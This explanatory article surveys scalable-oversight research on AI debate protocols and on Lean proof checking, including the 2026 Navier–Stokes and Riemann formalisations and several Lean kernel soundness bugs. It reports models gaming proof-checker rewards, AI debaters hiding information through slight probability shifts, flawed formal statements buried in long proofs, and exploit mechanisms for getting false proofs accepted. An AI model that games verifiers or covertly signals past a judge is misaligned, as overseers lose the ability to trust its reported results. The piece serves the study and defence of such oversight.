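A proof checker avoids this problem by checking every step. If Alice had to submit a formal proof that the number is prime, Lean's kernel would check the whole proof and reject it at an invalid step, so nobody would need to know in advance where that step was. Listing 10³⁰⁰ divisions isn't feasible, so Alice would need a shorter proof, and none exists if the claim is false. The drawback is that honest debaters must also produce complete proofs, even for true claims that are hard to formalise.

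Examining a single leaf is safe when Bob can check the complete argument himself, because he can run the checker, find the invalid step and point the judge to it. Bob can do this in doubly-efficient debate, where the record is complete and he redoes it. Obfuscation becomes possible when there is no complete record and Bob's opponent only promises to fill in whichever part he asks for.

Sometimes the judge can also apply a mechanical check to a claim higher in the debate tree. In the example, the judge's computer could run the Miller–Rabin test on the number and reject Alice's claim without a debate. This works because the claim is fully specified, whereas no such test exists for the claim that a legal contract has no loopholes.

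### Estimating instead of attacking

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras first published prover-estimator debate in 2025. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, so he doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the last level, the judge compares Bob's probability with a human judgment.

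Suppose Alice splits the possible divisors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a divisor. Bob knows that one does, but not which, so he gives each subclaim a probability of 0.9. If Alice says that one of these probabilities is too low, she gains 0.1 if the range has no divisor and loses 0.9 if it has one. If she picks a range at random, her average gain is zero. She can expect to gain only if she knows more than Bob about where the divisor is. At the start, Bob also gives the main claim a low probability, so Alice gets little reward for asserting it.

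The intermediate levels have no human judgment to compare with, so Alice is rewarded there for predicting inconsistencies between Bob's estimate for a claim and his later estimates for its parts.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her from gaining on average from false claims and needs only somewhat more computing power than hers. How much more depends heavily on q, the number of subclaims at each level. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), which is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten.

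Protecting an honest Alice is harder. Suppose her main claim is true and rests on ten subclaims, all true and all necessary. A dishonest Bob gives the main claim a probability of only 0.3. He can justify this by saying there is a 70% chance that exactly one subclaim is false, but he can't tell which. Spreading that chance equally gives each subclaim a probability of 0.93. His error is 0.7 on the main claim but only 0.07 on each subclaim, and it shrinks again at every further level.

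The protocol therefore requires arguments to be stable. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε. With ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10. If a claim needs support from a majority of studies and two thirds support it, ρ is 4, however many studies there are. To make up for the shrinking errors, the protocol multiplies the available reward by ρ at each level.

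Stability protects only honest provers. If Alice's argument is unstable, the protocol still prevents her from gaining from a false claim, but it may reject a true one. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the definition of stability that had invalidated the main theorem.

Mathematical proofs are extremely unstable arguments, since one false step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for subclaims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The proof checker then handles the unstable mathematical arguments that prover-estimator debate rejects. But many claims fall into neither group, such as a legal argument in which every step is necessary and depends on judgment.

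### A failed attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models to play this game using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Alice and Bob both started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Commercial language models, rather than people, decided the leaf claims by majority vote.

Training changed very little. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and his probabilities didn't become reliably better. Alice's average reward remained mostly negative, and she behaved almost the same as the original model. In a sample debate from a run with a 3-billion-parameter model, her subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%. An 8-billion-parameter model did no better after four days of training.

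Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, because rewards that favour honesty in theory don't give the models a usable learning signal, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Even the largest model was small by current standards, the debates were shallow, and the verdicts at the leaves were only weakly related to the truth. An Alice who can't write a relevant subclaim can't play the game properly, so her failure is weak evidence about its incentives. The experiment also didn't test obfuscated arguments.

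Guan and Hou's first proposed remedy is to start with leaf claims that a program can decide, such as whether a quotation appears in the passage, and to continue only once the verdicts are stable. This would remove one source of noise and show whether the remaining sources are enough to prevent learning.

### How many human answers, and how reliable

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is one of several 2026 papers on how little a judge needs to decide a debate. It counts the bits of the debate that the judge must read. For a circuit of about a million logic gates, 23 bits are enough. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate that he says is wrong. The judge then reads that gate's number (20 bits), its claimed output (1 bit) and its two inputs (2 bits). More generally, for any problem that debate can decide efficiently, the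 number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the input's length. But the debaters in this model are all-powerful, so obfuscation can't arise. Checking a gate is also a machine step, and the result doesn't measure how often people answer correctly.

The number of human answers goes up again when the debaters have limited power. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice states which of her subclaims are true, and Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors or picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument. He doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. If Alice says that two thirds of 99 papers support her, Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false one at random from those. If she says 50 of the 99 do, one error would overturn the majority, and Bob can win by pointing this out.

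Over d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ per debate, so the judge repeats the debate until a lie would almost certainly have been caught. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the probability is at least 1 in 1,024, and about 4,700 debates give a 99% chance of catching Alice. Each debate ends in one human query, which makes 4,700 queries a lot for one claim, but far fewer than the 99⁵ (about 9.5 billion) leaves in the full argument. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human query, but Alice would have to write out all 9.5 billion leaves.

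Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such arguments if it treats human judgment as a black box and every leaf is a different question. This limit doesn't automatically apply to leaves that a program decides, because the debaters and the judge can inspect the program as well as run it.

The new protocol's guarantee holds for each individual claim, while that of prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. But the proof still requires human answers at the leaves to always be right, and repeating the debate makes the protocol more sensitive to human error. If people erred on 1% of leaf claims, an honest Alice would lose about 47 of the 4,700 debates, while a dishonest Alice might lose only four or five because of her lies. A judge counting losses would mostly be measuring human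 error. A program that decides the leaves correctly would remove these errors, so mechanical leaves are more valuable here than in a debate that runs only once.

Even when human answers are accurate, Alice's probabilities need only be approximately right in the protocol for uncertain answers. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that she can shift them slightly to convey something the debate isn't about. In their example, she correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe but chooses evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. With K = 1, she can shift every probability by almost 1/2,400 with hardly any effect on her chance of winning. The information she conveys grows with the square of the shift times the number of steps, so with a shift of this size it could become substantial over a few million steps.

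Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also object to a persistent drift over many steps. With K = 1, a window of 256 steps is long enough to catch a shift of 1/2,400, and a window four times as long is enough to catch a shift half that size. The judge then has to estimate human opinion on every question in the window instead of on one. Alice has little room for such shifts in machine steps, because their outcomes are certain.

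## The Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations and the question of what it proves

Alice can't bias a proof check, but she may write the statement it checks. If her statement differs from the question people asked, a valid proof of it answers a different question. Mathematicians faced this problem in September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations together with a Lean proof. No debate took place, but readers were in the same position as a judge who has left the leaf claim to a proof checker. Lean's kernel had accepted a formal theorem, and they had to work out what the theorem meant.

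### Four statements and two theorems

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so. If it doesn't, it forms a singularity, where the speed in the equations grows without limit within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that singularities can form. About 10,000 AI agents running an unreleased model found the proof within 88 hours. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean and check it. Researchers call such translation by a model autoformalization.

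In OpenAI's construction, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inward. The vortex stretches and shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps its energy finite even as its speed grows without bound.

Clay's official problem asks for a proof of any one of four statements. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, a Lean file, states all four formally:

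| | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | unbounded | none | every smooth flow stays smooth forever |
| B | periodic (the flow repeats in every direction) | none | every smooth flow stays smooth forever |
| C | unbounded | smooth | some smooth starting flow and force have no smooth solution for all time |
| D | periodic | smooth | some smooth starting flow and force have no smooth solution for all time |

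OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. According to *NavierStokesAndEuler*, OpenAI's description of its Lean files, each statement has its own theorem, and both theorems cover every positive viscosity (internal friction). The theorem for C states that, for some smooth starting flow and smooth force, no solution whose kinetic energy stays below some fixed bound remains smooth forever.

As described, the theorems don't refer to a vortex, a fluid at rest or infinite speed, which are part of the construction inside the proof. To have the kernel check that the fluid starts at rest, someone would need a theorem that includes this condition.

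### What the force may do

The equations are

∂v/∂t + (v·∇)v = νΔv − ∇p + f  and  ∇·v = 0

Here v is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f the outside force. The second equation makes the fluid incompressible by requiring the divergence of v, the rate at which fluid spreads out from a point, to be zero everywhere.

If f could be anything, a singularity would be easy to produce, because one could take any incompressible flow that reaches infinite speed, put it into the first equation, and solve for f. Normally this force becomes infinite or jagged when the flow breaks down, which C rules out by requiring a smooth force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose work OpenAI's agents relied on, had come close by building singular flows out of infinitely many layers. Each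 layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force could lose its smoothness. In OpenAI's solution, the terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum and viscosity all become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

C and D explicitly allow a force, so its presence is no reason to reject the result. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* nevertheless called the force the crux, and took OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of doubt. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem, told Quanta that he was thrilled the problem was solved, but this was a first reaction within about a day of the announcement, not a review. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its own review would be "deliberately unhurried". Clay's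 rules require at least two years in print and general acceptance among mathematicians.

OpenAI's theorems rely on an outside force, so they left A and B open. A and C could both be true, because every unforced fluid might stay smooth while some forced fluid breaks down. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a 79-page paper claiming a singularity with no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls this result stronger than OpenAI's. An unforced singularity from a suitable starting flow would also prove C, because zero is a smooth force. When Hindustan Times reported on the paper, a data file needed for a key step was still missing, and nobody outside the team had checked the claim.

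Buckmaster also questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on unpublished drafts that he and Alpöge kept in its coding tool. OpenAI denied this. A proof checker can't help with that dispute, since a proof is equally valid wherever its ideas came from.

### What was left for readers to check

Lean's kernel checked that the two formal theorems follow from Lean's axioms and the definitions in OpenAI's files. Readers still had to judge whether those definitions give terms like "smooth force" and "solution" the same meaning as in Clay's problem. A commenter on computer scientist Lance Fortnow's blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) thought an error in coding the problem statement was more likely than a bug in Lean, but added that someone had presumably checked the statement by then.

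One condition in the definition of the force shows how much depends on such a check. In C, the force must be smooth and must also fade, both at great distances and over time, faster than any power. OpenAI's one-sentence summary of the theorem mentions only smoothness, though OpenAI identifies the theorem with C, which includes the fading. Suppose the Lean definition had left it out. Take any smooth, incompressible swirl w(x) confined to a bounded region, and let the fluid move with velocity t·w(x). It starts at rest and speeds up steadily. With zero pressure, the force that produces this motion is

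f = w + t²(w·∇)w − νtΔw

This force is smooth, and the fluid never forms a singularity, but the fluid's energy grows with t² without bound. Smooth solutions with finite energy are unique, so no smooth solution has bounded energy. The summary sentence would therefore be true of this fluid, and Lean's kernel would accept a short proof of it that does not address the prize problem.

### The January claim and its broken target

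In *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, posted on the Lean forum in January, eight months earlier, Freeman (2026) asked where people were discussing David Budden's claim to have a Lean proof about the same equations. Participants replied that Budden had never posted a complete proof. His early files didn't compile, and the one that did was far from a solution. Forum members also found that the formal statement Budden said he was using was broken, so the problems began before there was any proof for the kernel to accept and people to interpret, as there was in September.

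The statement came from a collection of prize problems published by the LeanDojo project. It defined a solution as a package of data that included T, how long the solution lasts, and the domain in which the equations must hold. T had to be a real number, but a solution counted as lasting forever only if T equalled infinity, which no real number does. Tomas Skrivan, a forum member, noticed this. Another member, Mirek Olšák, then proved in a few lines of Lean that, under this definition, no fluid has a smooth solution for all time.

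The domain had a default value, which whoever wrote the file had apparently mistaken for a fixed one. Anyone proving something about a solution could replace its domain with the empty set, where the equations hold trivially because there are no points to check. Less than three hours after Skrivan first raised his doubts, Olšák took a solution that was supposed to break down at time T, replaced its domain with the empty set, and extended it to T + 1. This proved that no solution breaks down under LeanDojo's definitions, which also imply that no solution lasts forever.

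The overall question called for a proof that either smooth solutions always exist or a breakdown sometimes occurs. If the two halves had been exact opposites, the claim would have had the form "P or not P", which Lean can prove in one line without showing which half is true.

Skrivan worried that an AI system might discover such a flaw and bury it in the middle of a long, impressive proof. The replacement he drafted the next day was also flawed. It required the starting flow to be smooth and to fade at a distance, but not to be incompressible. It therefore allowed a starting flow that spreads outward from a point. Any solution must be incompressible at all later times and, because it is smooth, at the start too. This flow is not incompressible, so it has no solution, and the draft's version of C follows immediately, without any force or singularity. Nobody in the thread pointed this out.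 The version Google DeepMind now publishes requires an incompressible start and states A to D separately.

### When 1 + 0 = 0

LeanDojo's mistakes were at least visible in the definitions. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gave an example in which the theorem itself looks perfectly clear but means something else:

```
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
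```

The first line makes the plus sign stand for multiplication of natural numbers. The second states that 1 + 0 = 0 and proves it by computing both sides. Since 1 × 0 is 0, the kernel correctly accepts the proof. The file compiles, a tool that replays the proof through the kernel accepts it, and Lean reports no unusual axioms. When a user asks Lean to display the theorem, it prints "1 + 0 = 0".

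A reader would notice the trick in a two-line file but could easily miss it among thousands of lines. An AI system can produce such a trick without intending to deceive. If training rewards accepted proofs, a model that happens to find the shortcut is rewarded and learns to repeat it, as Rute and others in the discussion warned.

Rute proposed comparing the submission with a statement written by a trusted party, a safeguard that the Lean Language Reference now recommends for high-risk uses. The trusted party puts the theorem in a separate file, which Lean users call a challenge file, and leaves the proof blank. A tool then checks that the submission proves exactly this theorem and uses no extra axioms. In the challenge file, the plus sign means addition, so the fake theorem doesn't match.

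Two tools that do this are SafeVerify, written by a forum member, and Comparator, from the organisation that develops Lean. With both, someone still has to check that the challenge file states the intended problem. Rute (2025) acknowledged in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* that the target itself could be wrong. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes repository includes its own challenge files for Comparator. A match with one shows that the long proof hasn't changed the meaning of that file. It doesn't show that the file agrees with Clay's problem, so somebody other than OpenAI has to read the file and check.

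### A statement written before the proof

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had a better reference for what it was meant to prove. He released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, produced with Anthropic's model Claude. He didn't have to write the formal statement of the hypothesis because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained one that experts had examined.

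According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers put the statement in a short file of its own that imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement exactly. This closed a gap that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had described eight days before the release. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) recounts his worry that someone could make a false proof look valid by quietly changing one definition or adding one axiom in a huge body of code.

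The communities certified the statement and the proof separately. Understanding AI wrote that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. That leaves out the possibility that the statement is wrong, which additional checkers would not reveal. This risk is small here because mathematicians had settled on the definition before anyone had a proof to defend.

### How much cheaper it is to check a statement

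Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, sees this division of labour as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose arguments are too long to read. A machine checks the proof, and a person checks only whether the formal statement expresses the intended question. He admits that checking the statement isn't trivial, and that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof. But he argues that it is "dramatically cheaper" to check the statement than the proof.

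His example is Fermat's Last Theorem. Its proof takes hundreds of pages, but in Lean the statement fits on one line:

```
∀ x y z n : Nat, n > 2 → x * y * z ≠ 0 → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

A reader needs to know a few symbols and check that they have their usual meanings. A comparison tool can do the checking.

Navier–Stokes is a harder test because a reader has to understand definitions of divergence, an allowed starting flow, an allowed force and a solution before reaching statement C in Google DeepMind's file. The definition of an allowed force bounds all of the force's derivatives by a formula whose quantifiers come in a particular order. Other details depend on Lean's conventions. A Lean function must return something for every input, so Mathlib sets the derivative to zero wherever none exists. The file defines divergence through this derivative, so a velocity field has zero divergence,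 and counts as incompressible, wherever it isn't differentiable. This does no harm, because a separate clause requires the velocity to be smooth. A reader who checks each definition on its own could miss the problem or the reason it is harmless.

Miranda is right that checking these definitions is less work than checking the proof, but that is little evidence of how reliably people check them. The fault in Skrivan's draft was a single missing condition in a few dozen lines, and its readers included experienced Lean users. Even in a short text, one wrong symbol can make the theorem trivial.

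Formal statements of famous problems are easier to check because many people read them. In the discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow thought it much harder to check an arbitrary lemma from a new paper. He thought an average referee would struggle to establish that the Lean and written versions match, even with an honest and cooperative author. The lemma may also depend on concepts that Mathlib lacks. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures, which includes the Navier–Stokes file, had more than 4,000 lines of supporting material that wasn't yet in Mathlib. Joseph Myers, a participant in the same discussion, said that people may need basic results about a definition before they can be confident that it means what it should. Most leaf claims in an AI debate would resemble Chow's arbitrary lemma more than a famous problem like the Riemann hypothesis.

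### Statements that only a model has checked

When models translate thousands of statements, nobody can give each one the attention that the Riemann hypothesis received. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) notes that expert translations are too expensive to produce at scale. One informal argument can also have many correct formal versions, so a mismatch with an expert's version doesn't prove an error.

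They score each translation on eight properties instead. The proof checker decides five, such as whether the types of the objects are consistent. The other three compare the translation with the original: whether its symbols refer to things in the text, whether its claims match claims in the text, and whether it leaves anything out. The experiments used a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, as the judge. After each round, the system repairs the property with the worst score.

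On ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, the repairs raised one frontier model's pass rate from 49.8% to 70.5%. Four smaller models had pass rates from 10.4% to 65.6% after repair. These results show that translation is still unreliable, but they don't measure how often the translations are faithful, because a model compared them with the original text. When Xu and colleagues tried three judge models on ProofNet, the pass rates were 65.9%, 66.5% and 69.2%. Despite these similar averages, the judges may have passed different translations, and some of the translations they passed may have been unfaithful.

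Their theory shows how the judge's errors limit the repairs. Let g be the remaining gap in quality, between 0 and 1, and η the judge's error rate. They assume that each round satisfies

next g ≤ (1 − λ)g + bη

on average, where λ is the share of the gap that a round removes and b measures the damage done by wrong verdicts. After many rounds the gap is at most bη/λ. With λ = 0.25, b = 1 and a judge that errs 5% of the time, the bound is 0.2, and further rounds don't lower it.

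Taking a majority vote among T verdicts helps if their errors are independent. The error rate is then at most exp(−2T(½ − η)²), so 50 votes would reduce an error rate of η = 30% to less than 2%. But if a model gets a Lean convention wrong, it will probably make the same error in all 50 votes, and other models trained on similar data might make it too.

Human review is also fallible. LeanDojo had given one of its Navier–Stokes formulations five out of five for completeness. Yaël Dillies, who reviews contributions to Google DeepMind's collection, said in the January thread that he had approved wrong statements the week before. He expected AI companies that use the collection as a benchmark to find most simple mistakes quickly, but suspected they might have a reason to keep the corrections to themselves.

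### Contesting a statement by its consequences

A debate would reward an opponent for revealing such mistakes. Suppose Alice proposes a formal version of the prize problem and Bob thinks it is unfaithful. Bob can use her definitions to prove a consequence in Lean. The kernel checks the proof, and the judge decides only whether the consequence is acceptable. If Bob instead explained the fault in her definitions, the judge would have to understand them.

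Against LeanDojo's version, Bob would use Olšák's theorem to prove that a motionless fluid with no force acting on it has no smooth solution for all time. The judge can see that this is absurd without knowing how Lean represents infinity, because the fluid can stay at rest. Against Skrivan's draft, Bob would prove C in a few lines from a starting flow that spreads outward. The judge would then have to decide whether an incompressible fluid can start that way.

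Bob has to choose tests that a wrong definition would fail. Google DeepMind's file includes several small theorems about divergence: it is zero for a field that is zero everywhere and for a constant field, the divergence of the sum of two differentiable fields is the sum of their divergences, and multiplying a differentiable field by a number multiplies its divergence by the same number. All of these would still hold if somebody had mistakenly defined divergence as zero for every field. A better test is the field v(x) = x, which flows away from the origin in all directions and should have divergence 3. With the mistaken definition, Bob could prove that its divergence is 0.

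A dishonest Bob could also use a harmless convention to make a good statement look bad. He might prove that, in Google DeepMind's file, a discontinuous velocity field counts as incompressible at the discontinuity. This is true and sounds damning. Alice would respond by proving that every velocity field that counts as a solution in the file is smooth, so the theorem's solutions can't include a discontinuous one. The judge must then understand why a strange consequence of one definition needn't affect the whole statement, which is harder than recognising an absurdity.

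A Lean proof can settle some disagreements about wording without a judge. Skrivan wasn't sure whether the equations should hold for t > 0 or for t ≥ 0. The two versions have the same solutions because of smoothness up to the starting time, and if Alice proves this in Lean, the choice no longer matters.

The nearest real examples are checks that people carried out without a debate. The January exchange on the forum had a contested statement and machine-checked absurd consequences, but no opponent defended the statement and no outside judge decided. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that in November a mathematician named Sutherland instead examined whether the Riemann proof also yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. A faulty definition would probably have broken some of these equivalences, though a mistake shared by both statements could go undetected.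 Eric Wieser suggested a similar check for Navier–Stokes in the thread that Freeman started. He proposed adding known results to the file, because AI systems will probably prove those long before the open problem and expose errors in the definitions on the way. These cases show that the method can find mistakes, but not how often trained debaters would find the revealing consequence or how often a judge would recognise it.

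A statement can be unfaithful without having any absurd consequences for Bob to find, just as a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. Suppose the judge wants to know whether a fluid can break down without an external force, and Alice offers C. Everything Bob can derive from C may be reasonable, so he has to point out that C allows a force, and the judge has to say which question was meant. The official text doesn't always settle what was meant either. Clay had to add an erratum requiring the pressure in the periodic problem to be periodic, like the velocity. A translation that followed the original wording exactly would have had the same omission.

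## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted

Even when everyone agrees on a formal statement, a proof check doesn't show that the statement is true if the checker accepts false proofs. On 25 July 2026, the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. Lean's kernel accepted the proof even though it was invalid.

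The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it's even, triples it and adds one if it's odd, and repeats. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has proved or refuted it. It is short enough that few people would worry about whether a formal version states it faithfully. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that both Lean and nanoda, an independent checker, accepted the false disproof. The post adds that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had bugs of this kind.

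A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a contradiction. In Lean the standard contradiction is the statement `False`, which should have no proof. Every other statement follows from `False`, so a single soundness bug is enough to prove anything, and Kumar could have used the same bug to prove that the Collatz conjecture is true.

### Two bugs that fitted together

In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes at length from a postmortem of the bug by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. The fault was in how the kernel checks certain data type definitions. For example, a user can define a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. To check this definition, the kernel generates a helper type that spells out the list. Some types also take an argument that their contents never use. The kernel lost these arguments when it generated the helper type,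 so it never checked them, and an invalid expression there could lead to a proof of `False`.

Ordinary source code can't trigger the bug because Lean's frontend, which translates source code into the kernel's language, checks the arguments and rejects the invalid one. The false proof bypassed the frontend with a metaprogram, which is code that runs while Lean builds a proof and can pass definitions directly to the kernel.

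Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, did check the argument, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a field from a structure, nanoda didn't verify the name of the structure's type. The false proof put an expression that exploited this bug in the place the official kernel didn't check. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix came out a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

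On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's disproof to a small proof of `False` and reported it. The developers posted a fix one hour later and released a corrected version of Lean the same day.

### The layers under a checked proof

Kumar's proof could also have passed Comparator, which compares a submission with a trusted statement. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which limits what the submission's code can do to the computer, and exports the proof to a data file. It then compares the theorem and axioms and replays the proof through the kernel, both outside the sandbox.

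None of these steps helps if the kernel is wrong. Exploiting the Collatz bug did not require altering the statement, adding an axiom or escaping the sandbox. The invalid definition remained in the export, and the kernel accepted it again during the replay. Comparator can also run nanoda, but this is optional and turned off in the sample configuration. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* therefore advised anyone who checks potentially malicious proofs to update both nanoda and Lean.

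Each layer of Lean's trusted base can fail in its own way:

| Layer | Job | Fault reported in 2026 | What blocked or revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontend and metaprograms | produce the proof | none needed, since a submission can include any code | the layers below |
| Kernel | checks every step | the Collatz bug and several others | sometimes another checker |
| Comparison tool | matches the theorem and axioms | none in these reports | |
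| Sandbox | contains the submission's code | a weakness in landrun, the sandbox program | an extra restriction in Comparator's recommended command |
| Runtime | manages memory and arithmetic | an overflowing counter | checkers that don't use Lean's runtime |
| Compiler | runs code that some proofs rely on | a wrong result from a string function | an extra axiom |

A fault's position in this table affects how dangerous it is. Patrick Hulin, with help from the model GPT-5.6 Sol, found another kernel bug that allowed a proof of `False`. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, a metaprogram could exploit the bug only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to get a false proof accepted. Comparator blocks this attack because it checks an exported file.

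The string fault was in compiled code, not the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function that extracts part of a string. When asked for one byte at an extremely large position, the function should return an empty string. Its logical definition does, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Lean lets a proof rely on the output of compiled code, so the company's researchers could prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from that "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's editor displayed its usual blue check marks. But a proof that relies on compiled code has an extra axiom, which appears when a user lists the theorem's axioms. Comparator would reject the proof under its usual list of three permitted axioms.

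The runtime fault was an integer overflow, like the bug in Alice's midpoint function. Lean counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, and on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make it overflow, so the kernel kept using memory that Lean had already freed. The attacker could extend this into a proof of `False`, even though the error was not in the kernel's logical rules.

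Even if all the layers work, a person may still have to read the answer. Suppose the judge wants Alice to settle whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The trusted file has a blank for her answer and requires a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to that answer. She should enter `True` or `False`, but she could enter the hypothesis itself and prove it equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so according to Reservoir, someone or something else must always check answers that fill in a blank.

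### What other checkers caught

The Collatz case led to a wider search. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists five confirmed soundness bugs, including Kumar's and Hulin's. Two of the five could affect people who used Comparator without another checker. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove `False`, two through the kernel and one through the overflowing counter.

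One of the kernel bugs involved how the kernel tests whether two expressions are equal by definition. This test can miss equalities. It might find that A equals B and B equals C, but fail to find that A equals C. The kernel stored successful tests in a way that filled in the missing equality, so the answer for A and C depended on what it had tested before. A carefully constructed proof could exploit this inconsistency. After Selsam's report, an OpenAI agent produced two different exploits.

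The other bug was in how the kernel handled expressions it couldn't classify as propositions or data. It treated them as data instead of rejecting them, which bypassed a rule that restricts what a proof may extract from another proof.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* reports how other checkers handled these faults. The table adds the Collatz bug, and includes lean4lean, a checker written in Lean:

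| Fault in the official checker | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked arguments (Collatz) | current version rejects the proof, older one accepted it | same bug |
| Equality depends on earlier tests | rejects both exploits | not reported |
| Unclear expressions treated as data | accepted the false proof | probably not affected |
| Overflowing counter | not affected | uses the same runtime |

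A second checker would have stopped some of these attacks, but its errors aren't independent of the first one's. Nanoda shared one bug with the official kernel, perhaps because both use similar methods. Lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because its developers had copied that part from the official kernel. An attacker who finds a different bug in each checker can also combine them to fool both, as Kumar's proof did.

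Adding more checkers still makes the attack harder if they really are different programs. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for checkers, runs them on valid and deliberately false proofs. One checker, *sonanoda*, rejected all 49 false proofs and accepted 100 of 102 valid ones. But sonanoda is an experimental modification of nanoda, so running both adds less protection than running two independent checkers would. The 49 rejections are also weak evidence about bugs that nobody has found yet.

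Another defence is to prove the checker itself correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a project that does this for parts of a Lean checker, and the work exposed a soundness bug. A complete proof would rule out whole classes of mistakes that tests can miss. However, nested data types like those in the Collatz case are among the parts that still lack a formal treatment. Lean also checks the correctness proof, so a bug in Lean could let through a false proof about the new checker. The new checker would also need a working compiler, runtime and hardware.

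Breitner's lean-inductive-models takes a narrower approach, translating Lean's data types into simpler ones and checking the result. It caught both exploits of the equality bug without anyone having to verify a whole kernel.

### A bet on whether experts would notice

In September 2026 two specialists in formal methods, the field that develops mathematical proofs about software, bet $256 on whether a false Lean proof would fool experts. For the pessimist to win, someone must publish an AI-generated proof within a year that passes Comparator and that at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss on the community's forum. The proof's flaw must then go undiscovered for at least 48 hours. The flaw can be a subtly wrong statement or an exploit of Lean or the software around it. The winner chooses which charity receives the money.

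The pessimist, who has worked in cybersecurity, points out that AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models using rewards from proof checkers. Training by reward keeps producing models that cheat, and those models are getting better. Some attacks may not need a flaw in Lean's code, because software can sometimes corrupt memory by exploiting the physics of a chip. The pessimist also suspects that OpenAI's models may have found some of the Lean bugs while trying to earn rewards. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* attributes the last three bugs to adversarial testing.

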